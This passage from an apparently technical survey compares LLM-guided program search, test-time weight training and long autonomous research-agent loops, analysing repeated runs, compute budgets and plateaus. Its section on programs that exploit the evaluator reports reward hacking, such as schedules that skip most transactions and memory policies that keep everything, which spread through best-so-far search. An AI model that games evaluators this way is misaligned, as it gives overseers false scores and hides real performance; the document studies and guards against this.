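| Circle packing | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
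| Heilbronn triangle | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |

On Cloudcast, EvoX went from last to first in the 40-run ranking because its best run found a better program than any other method did, although its typical run was poor. That ranking depends on a single best program per method, so another 40 runs might produce a different order.

The best way to divide a budget between runs and rounds also varied. With about 800 proposals for PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Oved and colleagues could find these splits only after running the full experiment, and they have no way to predict the best split for a new task.

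When many runs get stuck, a single long run is a poor use of rounds. Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, collected 928 runs from several research teams and found that in 12 of 24 set-ups, runs with the same set-up ended in clearly separate groups of scores. They used the records to simulate a simple policy that abandons a run when its best score has not improved for a given number of rounds and uses the remaining rounds for a new run. On a packing problem scored out of 100, this policy beat a single 50-round run by 18.9 points with the same total number of rounds. The best waiting time ranged from 2 to 22 rounds, so choosing it requires records of earlier runs with the same set-up.

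Restarting too often is also wasteful. In a similar analysis of programs that control machines, *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports that runs of 10 to 20 rounds came close to the best possible division of a budget, while single attempts and runs of 30 rounds did worse.

### Equal numbers of proposals can have unequal costs

A prompt that contains earlier programs is longer than one that only describes the task. A second study of the same five tasks, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that one proposal in a population search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives population search about six times as many tokens.

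With equal tokens and cheating programs excluded, population search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. These margins are probably a little low because the population searches were still improving when the comparison ended.

The Heilbronn result fits the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which returning to older programs also helped mainly on that problem. Researchers can learn which earlier programs are worth building on only from tasks where building on earlier programs helps, and Heilbronn is the only one of these five tasks where it clearly does.

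### Programs that exploit the evaluator

AdaEvolve's best program for transaction scheduling scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads. The task was to arrange all 100 so that they finish quickly, but the evaluator checked for repeated transactions and not for missing ones. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this gap. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, left out about 45 transactions, and only EvoX's, which scored 4,386, scheduled them all.

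When Oved and colleagues credited only programs that scheduled every transaction in the token study, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, and EvoX ranked first at 1.04. The exploit of skipping transactions had probably distorted the results on run length too. AdaEvolve appeared to need only 40 rounds on this task, but the exploit appears early in a run, and no program that scheduled every transaction could score higher afterwards.

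A program that scores high by using an exploit does lasting damage under the best-so-far rule, because all later programs descend from it. An archive keeps programs that don't use the exploit, but a search that favours high scores will rarely select them. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Separate runs limit the damage because an exploit in one cannot spread to the others.

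Other searches have found similar gaps. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. Two of them kept everything, because the evaluator never checked how much they kept. *AgentDiscover*, by Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), reports exploitable flaws in several evaluators from earlier studies. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) have a second agent read the code of each successful candidate. Their system bars any candidate this agent flags from becoming a parent, which protects the search only from exploits the agent recognises.

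### Which comparisons hold up

The comparison by Gupta and colleagues is the most reliable because it has many repeated runs and its scores come from mathematical constructions. OpenEvolve did worse than the best-so-far rule in that comparison, even though its longer prompts probably gave it more tokens.

The result may not extend to other models. *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) compared AdaEvolve and EvoX with a greedy baseline in more than 760 runs of up to 60 rounds. On the packing problem that Lin and colleagues also used, the greedy baseline had a median score of 21.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. EvoX raised this by 46 points, and AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. With GPT-5.4, AdaEvolve scored zero in 8 of 11 runs, while the greedy median was 28.7. GPT-OSS-20B ended near 44 with all three methods. Ellis and Castro aimed for at least five runs per set-up, and the larger differences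 are too large to dismiss as chance. But AdaEvolve and EvoX change much more than the choice of parent, so the results show that population methods can greatly raise or lower scores but don't isolate the effect of the population itself.

For self-editing agents, the repeated runs in *Hyperagents* make a solid case against the latest-version rule, but the case against the best-so-far rule still rests mainly on the Darwin Gödel Machine's single run per benchmark. On SWE-bench, the best-so-far run's score has a standard error of about 6 points if it came from 60 tasks. Selection also inflates scores more on a test that small than on the archive's 200 tasks, so the true gap may be wider than the reported ten points. However, a lucky early score may have held the best-so-far run back. If so, retesting its best agent would have been a remedy that took less compute than keeping an archive, but no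 published experiment has tried this.

We can learn very little from the close results, such as the few tasks that separated SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because differences that small could easily reverse if somebody ran the searches again.

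## Experiments that also update the weights

If a loop levels off because its model's weights are fixed, training the model should let the loop improve again. Several groups have tried this by training a model on its own attempts during the search. Most of them worked on programs for a single problem rather than on agents that edit themselves.

### Scaffold first, then weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises both the scaffold and the weights of a task agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. After each round, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the logs and either rewrites the scaffold or starts a training run. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay fixed. On all three reported tasks, the system rewrote the scaffold until the scores stalled and only then began training.

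| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal cases: pick the right charge out of 191 | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul: fast graphics-chip code for a step in protein-structure prediction | about 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training adds knowledge that no scaffold can supply, but they did not match compute. The training came on top of the scaffold rounds, and no scaffold-only run continued for as long, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of training from that of more search. On the legal task, the training also rewarded programs for their accuracy on the test cases, so 70.1% may overstate accuracy on new cases.

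The gene-data result is a poor example of a limit set by the weights. The first trained version improved the score by adding two lines of code that round the output to whole numbers and remove negative values. GPT-OSS-120B can write those lines without training, but the scaffold loop never proposed them, which suggests that the loop was searching badly.

### How a model trains on its own attempts

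TTT-Discover, the system whose search method Gupta and colleagues tested without its training, comes from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. It trains GPT-OSS-120B on one problem for 50 rounds:

1. The tree-search rule PUCT picks eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in all.
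3. The evaluator scores the attempts, and the search adds the results to the store.
4. One training step adjusts a LoRA adapter, so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the best in each group of 64.
5. The next round uses the adjusted model.

A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. Within a group, an attempt with score *R* gets the weight

w = e<sup>βR</sup> / (average of e<sup>βR</sup> over the group)

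and training makes the attempt more likely if *w* is above 1 and less likely if it is below. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. Suppose a group has only three attempts, with scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and β is 10. Their weights are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. Training for a higher average score would leave the middle attempt alone because it is exactly average, but this rule discourages it and favours only the best one. Because no single β worked well everywhere, the system sets it separately for each starting point.

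*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar loop around OpenEvolve's database, enlarged from 70 programs to 10,000. In each round, the loop draws 32 parent programs and the model writes 16 edits of each. The training method, GRPO, compares each edit's score with the average for all edits of the same parent, so it optimizes the average score rather than the maximum. Edits that fail to run or break the rules of the problem get a negative score. So do copies of programs already in the database, because the model could otherwise score highly by repeating the best program it has seen.

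### Switching the training off

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested what each part of TTT-Discover contributed on the TriMul task. They ran each version once, with the same number of attempts per run.

| Training | Choice of starting point | Best runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | PUCT | 1,203 µs |
| Full method | Mostly the best, sometimes random | 1,329 µs |
| Constant β | PUCT | 1,484 µs |
| For the average score | PUCT | 1,986 µs |
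| None | PUCT | 2,061 µs |
| Full method | Always from scratch | 5,274 µs |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 µs |

Scores stopped rising without training, and training got them past that plateau. But training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch instead of drawing on the store of earlier solutions. A simple rule that mostly continued from the best solution came fairly close to PUCT, so a trained loop may not need an elaborate way of choosing parents.

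The table also shows that this search, with the same base model and no training, found code about six times as fast as SIA's scaffold-only best of 12,483 µs. The two systems set up the task differently, but SIA's plateau was probably far from the best that GPT-OSS-120B could do with fixed weights.

The ThetaEvolve experiments let the untrained search run for longer. They used models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, with three runs per setting. The untrained searches had largely levelled off by the end on circle packing, on the third autocorrelation problem, and generally on the 8B model's tasks. In the third autocorrelation problem, the goal is to find a function, possibly with negative values, whose convolution with itself has a low peak. In the Hadamard problem, the program fills a 29 × 29 matrix with 1s and −1s to make its determinant as large as possible.

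| Task and model | Trained | Fixed, same number of rounds | Fixed, more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5B (higher is better) | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Circle packing, 8B (higher) | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| Third autocorrelation, 1.5B (lower) | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Third autocorrelation, 8B (lower) | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
| Hadamard, 1.5B (higher) | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
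| Hadamard, 8B (higher) | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Second autocorrelation, 8B (higher) | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

These are averages over the three runs. "More rounds" means three times as many for the smaller model, and 100 instead of 65 for the larger one. Training gave a better average in six of the seven rows. The exception is the small model on the Hadamard problem, where the longer untrained search overtook the trained one on average, although the best single run came from training. This is the best evidence that updating weights can raise the level at which a search plateaus, because most of the untrained searches had little left to gain from extra rounds.

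Wang and colleagues then tested whether the changes to the weights were useful. They froze the small model after 150 rounds of training on circle packing and started a new search with it. This search improved faster than one using the original model and reached a better result. The trained model also did better on average on problems it had not trained on. Rewarding the model only for edits in the right format brought no such benefit. Training that always started from the initial program did worse than a search that built on earlier programs without training the model, which resembles what happened in TTT-Discover's from-scratch runs.

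### A better average can mean a worse maximum

Beck and colleagues got a different result when they trained the models from their Hill Sampling study, which have 20 to 32 billion parameters. They used evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. In each round, they generated 32 random changes to the model's weights and tested each change and its exact opposite, which gave 64 slightly different models. The update moved the weights towards the changes that scored better than their opposites.

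On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. The best score was highest with a learning rate of zero, when the 64 noisy models wrote programs but the underlying weights never changed. Ordinary sampling from the original model did better than that, but not as well as Hill Sampling.

Training can raise a model's average score while lowering the best score it reaches in many attempts. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 512 attempts will then score about 90. If training raises the mean to 65 but halves the standard deviation, the best of 512 will score only about 80. The model has become more reliable, but a search that keeps only the best attempt will get a worse result.

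TTT-Discover's weighting is meant to avoid this. It trains the model to increase

(1/β) log(average of e<sup>βR</sup>)

which, for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, equals μ + βσ²/2. When β is close to zero, only the mean counts. In the example, the original model has the higher value whenever β is above about 0.13, so training with a larger β would not favour the change.

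But training for the average can't fully explain the poor results with evolution strategies. Beck and colleagues also tried scoring each noisy model by the best of eight attempts, and this still did worse than ordinary sampling. When they saw that the models' answers became less varied during training, they prevented this by raising the sampling temperature, but the best scores did not improve. ThetaEvolve also trained for the average, yet its best scores rose.

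A more likely reason is that these models edited the original program every time. In the other two studies, too, training achieved little unless the search built on earlier solutions. When Beck and colleagues combined evolution strategies with Hill Sampling on Erdős' problem, the combination did about as well as Hill Sampling alone. That test allowed only ten weight updates, compared with TTT-Discover's 50, and each update used only the differences between pairs of noisy models. The study is good evidence that this low-compute form of training is not worth adding to a short search, but much weaker evidence about gradient training over a longer one.

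### Training a second model instead

Two other systems keep the model that solves the problem fixed and train a second model to guide it. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model writes a description of a change to try, and a much stronger fixed model, GLM-5.2, writes the code. Training the small model raised the score on a puzzle about packing irregular pieces from 84.85 to 91.89 with the same number of attempts. On TriMul, it reduced the runtime only from 1,257 to 1,226 µs.

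Changing the prompt had effects of a similar size. When Jiang and colleagues also showed the trained guide a summary of a second parent, the TriMul runtime fell to 1,167 µs, but the packing score dropped to 82.12. Because each setting has only one reported result, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is luck. Training the 8B model to write the whole program worked very badly, with a packing score of 41.63 and a TriMul runtime of 9,665 µs. Which model wrote the code clearly mattered more than whether the guide was trained.

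The second system is closer to self-improvement, because the model being trained writes scaffolds. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write prompts, tools and control code for a fixed solver, and rewards it when the solver finds a better solution. With the trained writer's final result scaled to 1, an untrained writer reached 0.14 on circle packing and 0.21 on the Hadamard problem. The paper also compares training the writer with training the solver directly, using the same total number of writer and solver runs. Training the writer gave a better result on both problems tested, and reached it sooner. Each result comes from a single search.

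When Ma and colleagues gave the scaffolds to five other fixed models, the models' average scores over 11 tasks rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points. So a solver with fixed weights may still improve a lot with a better scaffold, even when the model writing its scaffolds has stopped finding better ones. We can't tell from this experiment whether the untrained writer would eventually have found the same scaffolds.

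### A memory that did as well as training

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory. Every few rounds, the fixed model turns its failures into short guidelines and extracts the ideas behind edits that raised the score. Before later edits, it picks ideas from this memory and adapts them into an instruction for the current program. Half of the attempts get this instruction, and the other half see only the guidelines.

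The rest of each system stayed the same, including the rule for choosing parents. The search with memory beat the published result with training in all nine combinations of system, model and problem. The search with neither training nor memory beat training in only two of the nine, and by small margins. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score on the second autocorrelation problem was 0.9537 with neither, 0.9591 with training and 0.9608 with memory. The search with memory used about 83% to 85% less computation than training and took roughly half as long.

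The trained results came from the original papers rather than new runs, so luck and differences in set-up could explain some of the narrow wins. Even then, a better scaffold did at least about as well as training, with about a sixth of the computation. ThetaEvolve's untrained searches ran for up to three times as many rounds as its trained ones, but if training took as much computation there as in this comparison, the untrained searches still used less in total.

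### The bounds on Erdős' problem

Many of these systems tried Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, where a lower bound is better.

| Method | Model | Weights | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | trained | 0.380932 |
| TTT-Discover | GPT-OSS-120B | trained | 0.380876 |
| TTT-Discover's search without training | GPT-OSS-120B | fixed | 0.380945 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | GPT-OSS-120B | fixed | 0.380906 |
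| Hill Sampling | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | fixed | 0.380898 |
| Hill Sampling | GPT-OSS-20B | fixed | 0.380882 |
| SimpleTES | GPT-OSS-120B | fixed | 0.380868 |
| TTT-Discover's search with a memory | GPT-OSS-120B | fixed | 0.380862 |

TTT-Discover's bound of 0.380876 beats both Hill Sampling results, but it used a model several times larger. Replacing Mistral-Small with GPT-OSS-20B improved Hill Sampling's bound by about 0.000015, more than twice the remaining gap to TTT-Discover. The number of attempts also differed, and the Mistral-Small run needed about 36,000 to reach its record. We therefore can't attribute TTT-Discover's lead to training.

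Comparing only the rows with GPT-OSS-120B removes the difference in model size. Training beat the same search without training, but that search also did worse than independent attempts, so it was a weak baseline. SimpleTES keeps the weights fixed, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it as a search with a single model that refines several separate lines of solutions. In the results that Ma and colleagues collected, SimpleTES beat TTT-Discover on six of the seven tasks for which both systems had a score. For TriMul, Ma and colleagues timed both programs on the same chip, and SimpleTES's took 1,183 µs while TTT-Discover's took 1,291 µs. However, they did not match the two systems' budgets.

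### What a fair test would need

To test whether fixed weights keep a loop from improving further, a researcher would have to run it until it levels off and then continue with two copies. One would keep its weights fixed and continue improving its scaffold, while the other would also train its weights. Both would start with the same model, programs and records, and get the same total compute, including what they use for training and testing. The experiment would need several repeats and, if the candidates are agents, a test on tasks the loop hasn't used.

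No published experiment does all of this. SIA reached a plateau but then continued only with training. ThetaEvolve ran most of its untrained searches until they had nearly levelled off, but did not match compute or scaffold quality. The memory experiment kept the surrounding search the same and measured compute, but took its scores for trained models from other papers.

If only the trained copy improved, training would have been the better use of compute for that loop. A different scaffold might still have taken the fixed model closer to its ceiling, V\*(W). Such scaffolds exist for GPT-OSS-120B, since fixed-weight searches have matched or beaten TTT-Discover on several problems. But people designed those searches, so we don't know whether the model would have come up with them itself.

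These results don't show that the ceiling is unimportant either. The small model in the ThetaEvolve experiments gained a lot from training on circle packing, and nobody has shown that a better scaffold would help it as much. On Erdős' problem, there may be too little room left for improvement to reveal differences between the best methods. A better test would use a problem with plenty of room for improvement, on which a well-designed search with fixed weights still gets stuck.

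## Long autonomous research runs by a single agent

Coding agents that spend hours or days on one open-ended problem often stop improving while better solutions are still within reach. Their earlier reasoning also stays in the conversation with the model and biases what they try next, whichever version they are editing. Most searches over mathematical programs avoid this kind of bias.

### The autoresearch loop

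Many of these runs follow the loop in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. It lets an agent experiment overnight with the training of a small language model. One file prepares the data and measures results, and the agent may not change it. A second file contains the model and its training code, all of which the agent may edit. A third holds the human's instructions. Each round has four steps:

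1. The agent edits the training code.
2. The code trains the small model for five minutes on one graphics chip.
3. The evaluator measures how well the trained model predicts new text, in bits per byte (lower is better).
4. The agent keeps the edit if the result has improved, and otherwise discards it.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The process isn't self-improvement in the strict sense, because the code trains a different and much smaller model than the one that runs the agent. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that one run made 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

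Step 4 imposes the best-so-far rule, because it discards all other edits and leaves only the best version in the working code. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a loop like this "ratchetable" because it keeps or undoes each change based on a single number. Karpathy described the system as following a single path and wants later versions to work more like a research community.

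A method such as Hill Sampling normally shows the model only the current program, so the model's edits come from q(c | p). An autoresearch agent also has its earlier attempts in context, so its edits come from q(c | p, h), where *h* is the conversation so far. This history can help, because the agent can retry a discarded idea once the rest of the code has changed, but it can also keep the agent proposing similar ideas.

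### A hundred hypotheses under keep-or-revert

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that tested about a hundred hypotheses under this rule. The agent had to design an image classifier that could compare the features it extracts from an image but could not compare different positions in the image. Most published recipes rely on comparing positions, so the agent could not copy them. It ran one experiment at a time for about ten weeks and recorded the reason for each change and its result.

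On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first accepted change, which added a standard type of layer, produced 79.5% of that gain. The loop accepted nine of the first 13 hypotheses but six of the next 29, and those six added an average of 0.17 percentage points each. The agent kept proposing plausible ideas, but most were small variations on settings it had already tried.

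The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and changed its instructions to permit code changes and require support from the literature. Before this, 2 of 42 hypotheses involved changing the code rather than just the settings. Afterwards 16 of 21 did, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that what an agent is permitted and equipped to do matters most for its productivity, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the papers from that of the new instructions.

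Much of the agent's caution may have come from the workflow's rule rather than the model. The agent never went back to a discarded version, even during long plateaus, but the workflow required it to build on the current best version and gave it no way to keep several. The agent's behavior after a bold idea failed is better evidence about the model, because for several rounds it proposed only small changes, although the workflow allowed another bold one.

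The habit persisted in the last stage of the run, on the much larger ImageNet collection. After accepting one new component, the agent tried five narrow variations on it, and all five failed. While doing so, it wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation. When it finally tried a different kind of component, that failed too.

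The agent's record of past failures could also mislead it. Mixup, a technique that blends training images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it in a larger model on CIFAR-100. The agent carried over its CIFAR-10 setting and retested it only after the researchers told it to retune its training. A keep-or-revert loop tests each change once, with the rest of the program as it is at the time, so the result may not hold after the program changes.

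Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the greedy behaviour to the workflow and a smaller part to the model. They base this judgement on a single run and did not try the same agent under a different rule.

### Eight runs that stopped at different scores

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent many times on the same tasks. In one experiment, eight runs with the same model and starting point worked on p171, a programming contest problem, with a budget of about $100 each. Their scores leveled off at values ranging from 68.3 to 100.0, and large gaps remained after much more computation.

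In these runs, the agent decided which version to continue from and when to submit a program for scoring, and only its best score counted. The researchers imposed no keep-or-revert rule that would have forced it to reject stepping stones. The weaker runs still got stuck, although the agent may have chosen to work greedily.

To see what the runs were exploring, Cai and colleagues made a map of their programs:

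1. They took up to 51 different programs from each run, spaced evenly through it.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a detailed description of its method. The description left out names, comments and layout, so that programs would not seem similar just because they shared a coding style.
3. The same model compared three descriptions at a time, without seeing scores or dates, and ranked the three pairs from most to least similar.
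4. A fitting procedure placed every program on a flat map so that programs with similar methods were close together.

On p171 the programs formed five clusters, and each run mostly stayed in one of them. Cai and colleagues call these regions "idea basins".

They held back a fifth of the model's judgments to check the maps. Across five tasks, the distances on the maps agreed with 85% of the held-back judgments, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for assuming that programs from the same run are more alike. A second fitting procedure reached 83% and produced similar clusters with less distinct borders.

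This check shows that the map summarizes the model's judgments well, but not that those judgments are right. The same model wrote the descriptions and compared them, so a consistent mistake would pass the check. The method that produced the shaded regions divides any set of points into groups, whether or not there are real gaps between them. On a job-scheduling task, the groups overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins there.

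Even a perfect map could not prove that a run was trapped. Most programs are edits of earlier ones, so any long run will produce many similar programs. A run may also stay in one region because its approach is good. The scores make the map more informative. On another contest problem, AHC014, the two best runs shared one region and all the others were in a second one. This suggests that the weaker runs had settled on a worse approach, but there were only a few runs.

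Cai and colleagues expect runs to differ most on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. They tested this with three Qwen models on a logic puzzle, adding variables to make it harder. The spread between runs was largest when a model scored about half as well as a strong conventional solver. They take this as a sign that runs explore different basins, but a simpler explanation is that scores on a scale from 0 to 1 have little room to spread when their average is near either end. The experiment still gives a reason to avoid very easy and impossible tasks when comparing search methods.

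### Clearing the conversation and keeping the files

Cai and colleagues then tried to get runs out of their basins with a method they call fork-and-flush. Forking means starting several branches from the same point and continuing only the best. Flushing means clearing the chat history while keeping all the files. The standard schedule goes like this:

1. Four agents start from nothing, and each gets about 6% of the budget.
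2. The best one continues alone until the run has spent 33% of the budget.
3. Four new branches start from copies of its files, with empty chat histories. Each gets about 6% of the budget.
4. The best branch continues alone until the run has spent 66% of the budget.
5. The method repeats the fork, and the best branch uses what is left.

The method uses about 54% of its budget on branches it discards, so the winning line of work gets about 46%. A single run gets the whole budget, while each run in a best-of-four comparison gets 25%.

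The researchers compared these methods on 13 tasks with equal model budgets. To combine the results, they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. On the 11 less expensive tasks, they also tested flushing without forking, and forking with the old conversation intact. The table gives average scores on six of the tasks and the two overall averages.

| Task | Single run | Best of four | Flush only | Fork only | Fork-and-flush |
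|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing polyominoes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Contest problem p171 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| Contest problem AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| Contest problem p150 | 123.5 | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements | 24.6 | 26.2 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Recovering cryptographic secrets | 155.3 | 141.1 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |
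| Rescaled average, 13 tasks | 0.47 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Rescaled average, 11 tasks | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had a better average than the single runs on 12 of the 13 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about once in 600 comparisons. The exception was the cryptographic task, where a single long run solved the most cases.

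The size of the advantage is less certain. Rescaling gives tiny and large improvements the same weight, so a rise from 26.90 to 27.04 on a database task counts as much as the jump on AHC014. The researchers also set most budgets at the point where single runs had stopped improving, when a fresh start is most useful. They had tried three schedules on six of these tasks during development, so the chosen schedule may suit these tasks particularly well.

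Their original plan was to fork only when progress stopped. In 15 of 25 early runs, the budget ran out before this happened, partly because very small improvements kept resetting the timer used to detect a stall. So an agent can be stuck on one approach while its score still rises slowly.

### How the conversation keeps an agent in place

The most useful comparison is between fork only and fork-and-flush. Both use four branches, the same budget and the same rule for choosing the winner, but only fork-and-flush clears the conversation. Clearing it raised the rescaled average from 0.57 to 0.71 and improved results on 9 of the 11 tasks. If clearing had no effect, nine or more improvements would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

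Part of the lock-in therefore seems to come from the agent's conversation history rather than from the rule for choosing what to edit. Fork-and-flush also follows a single lineage, carrying forward one version and discarding the other branches, but it can leave a basin because a new agent sees the files without the reasoning that produced them. The records that SICA read before each edit may have similarly held it back.

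Clearing the conversation without forking was unreliable and lowered the average score on 5 of the 11 tasks. One polyomino run suggests why. After a late fork, three of the four new branches stayed close to the old program, while the fourth moved to a different region with its first submission. That branch won and led the run to a good final score. If one fresh start in four finds something new, a single fresh start will fail three times out of four, while four fresh starts will all fail only about a third of the time.

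On the main map, that jump was 43 times as long as a typical step in a single run. That map's fitting procedure exaggerates gaps between clusters, and under the second procedure the jump was about 10 times as long as a typical step. That was still more than twice the longest step any single run took after its first quarter. Some other forks improved the score without leaving the region, so escaping a basin isn't the only way the method helps.

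Telling the agent to try something different did not have the same effect. In each later fork, two of the four branches were told to choose a different approach, even if results became worse at first. These branches may have tried more varied ideas, but they won 81 of 178 rounds, slightly fewer than the 89 expected by chance.

Summarising the conversation also didn't stop the agents in the single runs from settling into basins. They periodically replaced their full chat history with a summary, but a summary can preserve the assumptions behind the current approach even when it drops the details.

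*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which coding agents at first improved faster than independent sampling, but fell behind it as their sessions grew towards 100 million tokens. So several shorter sessions can use the budget better than one long one. The paper also notes that an agent that has decided to stop tends to stop again if it resumes in the same conversation. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes a system that avoids long conversations by handing the work to a new agent when the old one can make no more progress. The new agent starts with an empty conversation, a digest of earlier findings, and an archive of code and results.

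An agent still needs a record of what it has tried. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares three ways to keep one. The first kept about six recent attempts in full and dropped the rest. The second kept short notes on about 42 attempts, using a third fewer tokens, and let the agent look up the full records. The third merged all older attempts into one length-limited summary. The methods found new best solutions at similar rates early in the run, but the paper concludes that shortening the context is not enough to sustain improvement. The agent also needs useful access to earlier results, which a single summary cannot provide as the history grows. In fork-and-flush, the files can serve as part of that record.

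This may help explain why Beck and colleagues gained nothing from adding diversity to Hill Sampling. That method writes every edit in a new prompt and makes many edits of the same program at once, so it already has most of what fork-and-flush adds to an agent.

### A population in the same loop

*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) changes Karpathy's loop to keep a small population of versions instead of one current version. It uses the same training task, five-minute limit and evaluator, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent. The versions have different roles. One has the best score, another uses little memory, and a third takes a clearly different approach. The agent can edit one version or move an idea from one version into another.

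They tested three forms of the system. In GEAR-Prompt, the agent manages the population by following written instructions. In GEAR-Fixed, ordinary code chooses the parents and decides which versions to keep. It favours parents whose earlier children improved on them, parents the search has used little, and parents that differ from recent choices. GEAR-Evolve starts with similar code but lets the agent rewrite it. Each form and the original loop had one run of 100 experiments. The gains in the table are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

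| System | Final score (lower is better) | Gain in first 25 experiments | Gain in all 100 | First experiment to beat the original loop's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 0.98232 | 15.2 | 15.7 | – |
| GEAR-Prompt | 0.98001 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 72 |
| GEAR-Fixed | 0.97914 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 84 |
| GEAR-Evolve | 0.97658 | 5.2 | 20.3 | 40 |

All three populations eventually beat the original single-lineage loop, but the loop gained more in the first 25 experiments. It found nothing better after experiment 50, while the populations kept improving. At experiment 50, the loop was still ahead of two of the three populations. This is what we would expect if populations use some of their early experiments on weaker versions and benefit from them later.

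The results are too few to show how large the benefit is. Cai and colleagues' experiments show how much repeated runs of the same agent can differ, and Jeddi and colleagues report only one run per system. Their runs also seem to have started from slightly different scores, although all began with the same code. GEAR-Fixed finished 3.2 thousandths ahead of the original loop but improved by only 1.6 thousandths more, so it had about half of its lead at the start.

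Jeddi and colleagues trace part of GEAR-Evolve's success to a change that at first made the score worse. In its second experiment, the agent increased the model from eight layers to nine, but the larger model learned too little in five minutes with the original batch size, which is the amount of text it processes before each update. The system kept the nine-layer version anyway. The agent later found that halving the batch size helped the eight-layer model. When it tried nine layers again with the smaller batches, the score improved, and ten layers soon worked as well.

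These two changes did work better together, but this doesn't show that the stored version was necessary, because the agent could have remembered the idea and tried it again without the old code. The original loop also rejected nine layers at first, then accepted them in experiment 18. It later failed twice with ten layers, whereas all three populations got at least ten to work. The role for low-memory versions may also have helped GEAR-Evolve, because smaller batches save memory, but a single-lineage loop could reward low memory use too.

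As with the instruction to try a different approach, asking an agent for variety was less effective than building it into the loop. When the agent only had written instructions for managing the population, 28 of its 29 combinations used the same two parents, and 14% of the combinations earned a place in the population. When code managed the population, the runs used 33 to 35 different pairs, and over 70% of the combinations earned a place. GEAR-Evolve's agent also changed that code six times, each time to prevent useless combinations, such as pairing a version with its own ancestor.

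### Returning to earlier branches

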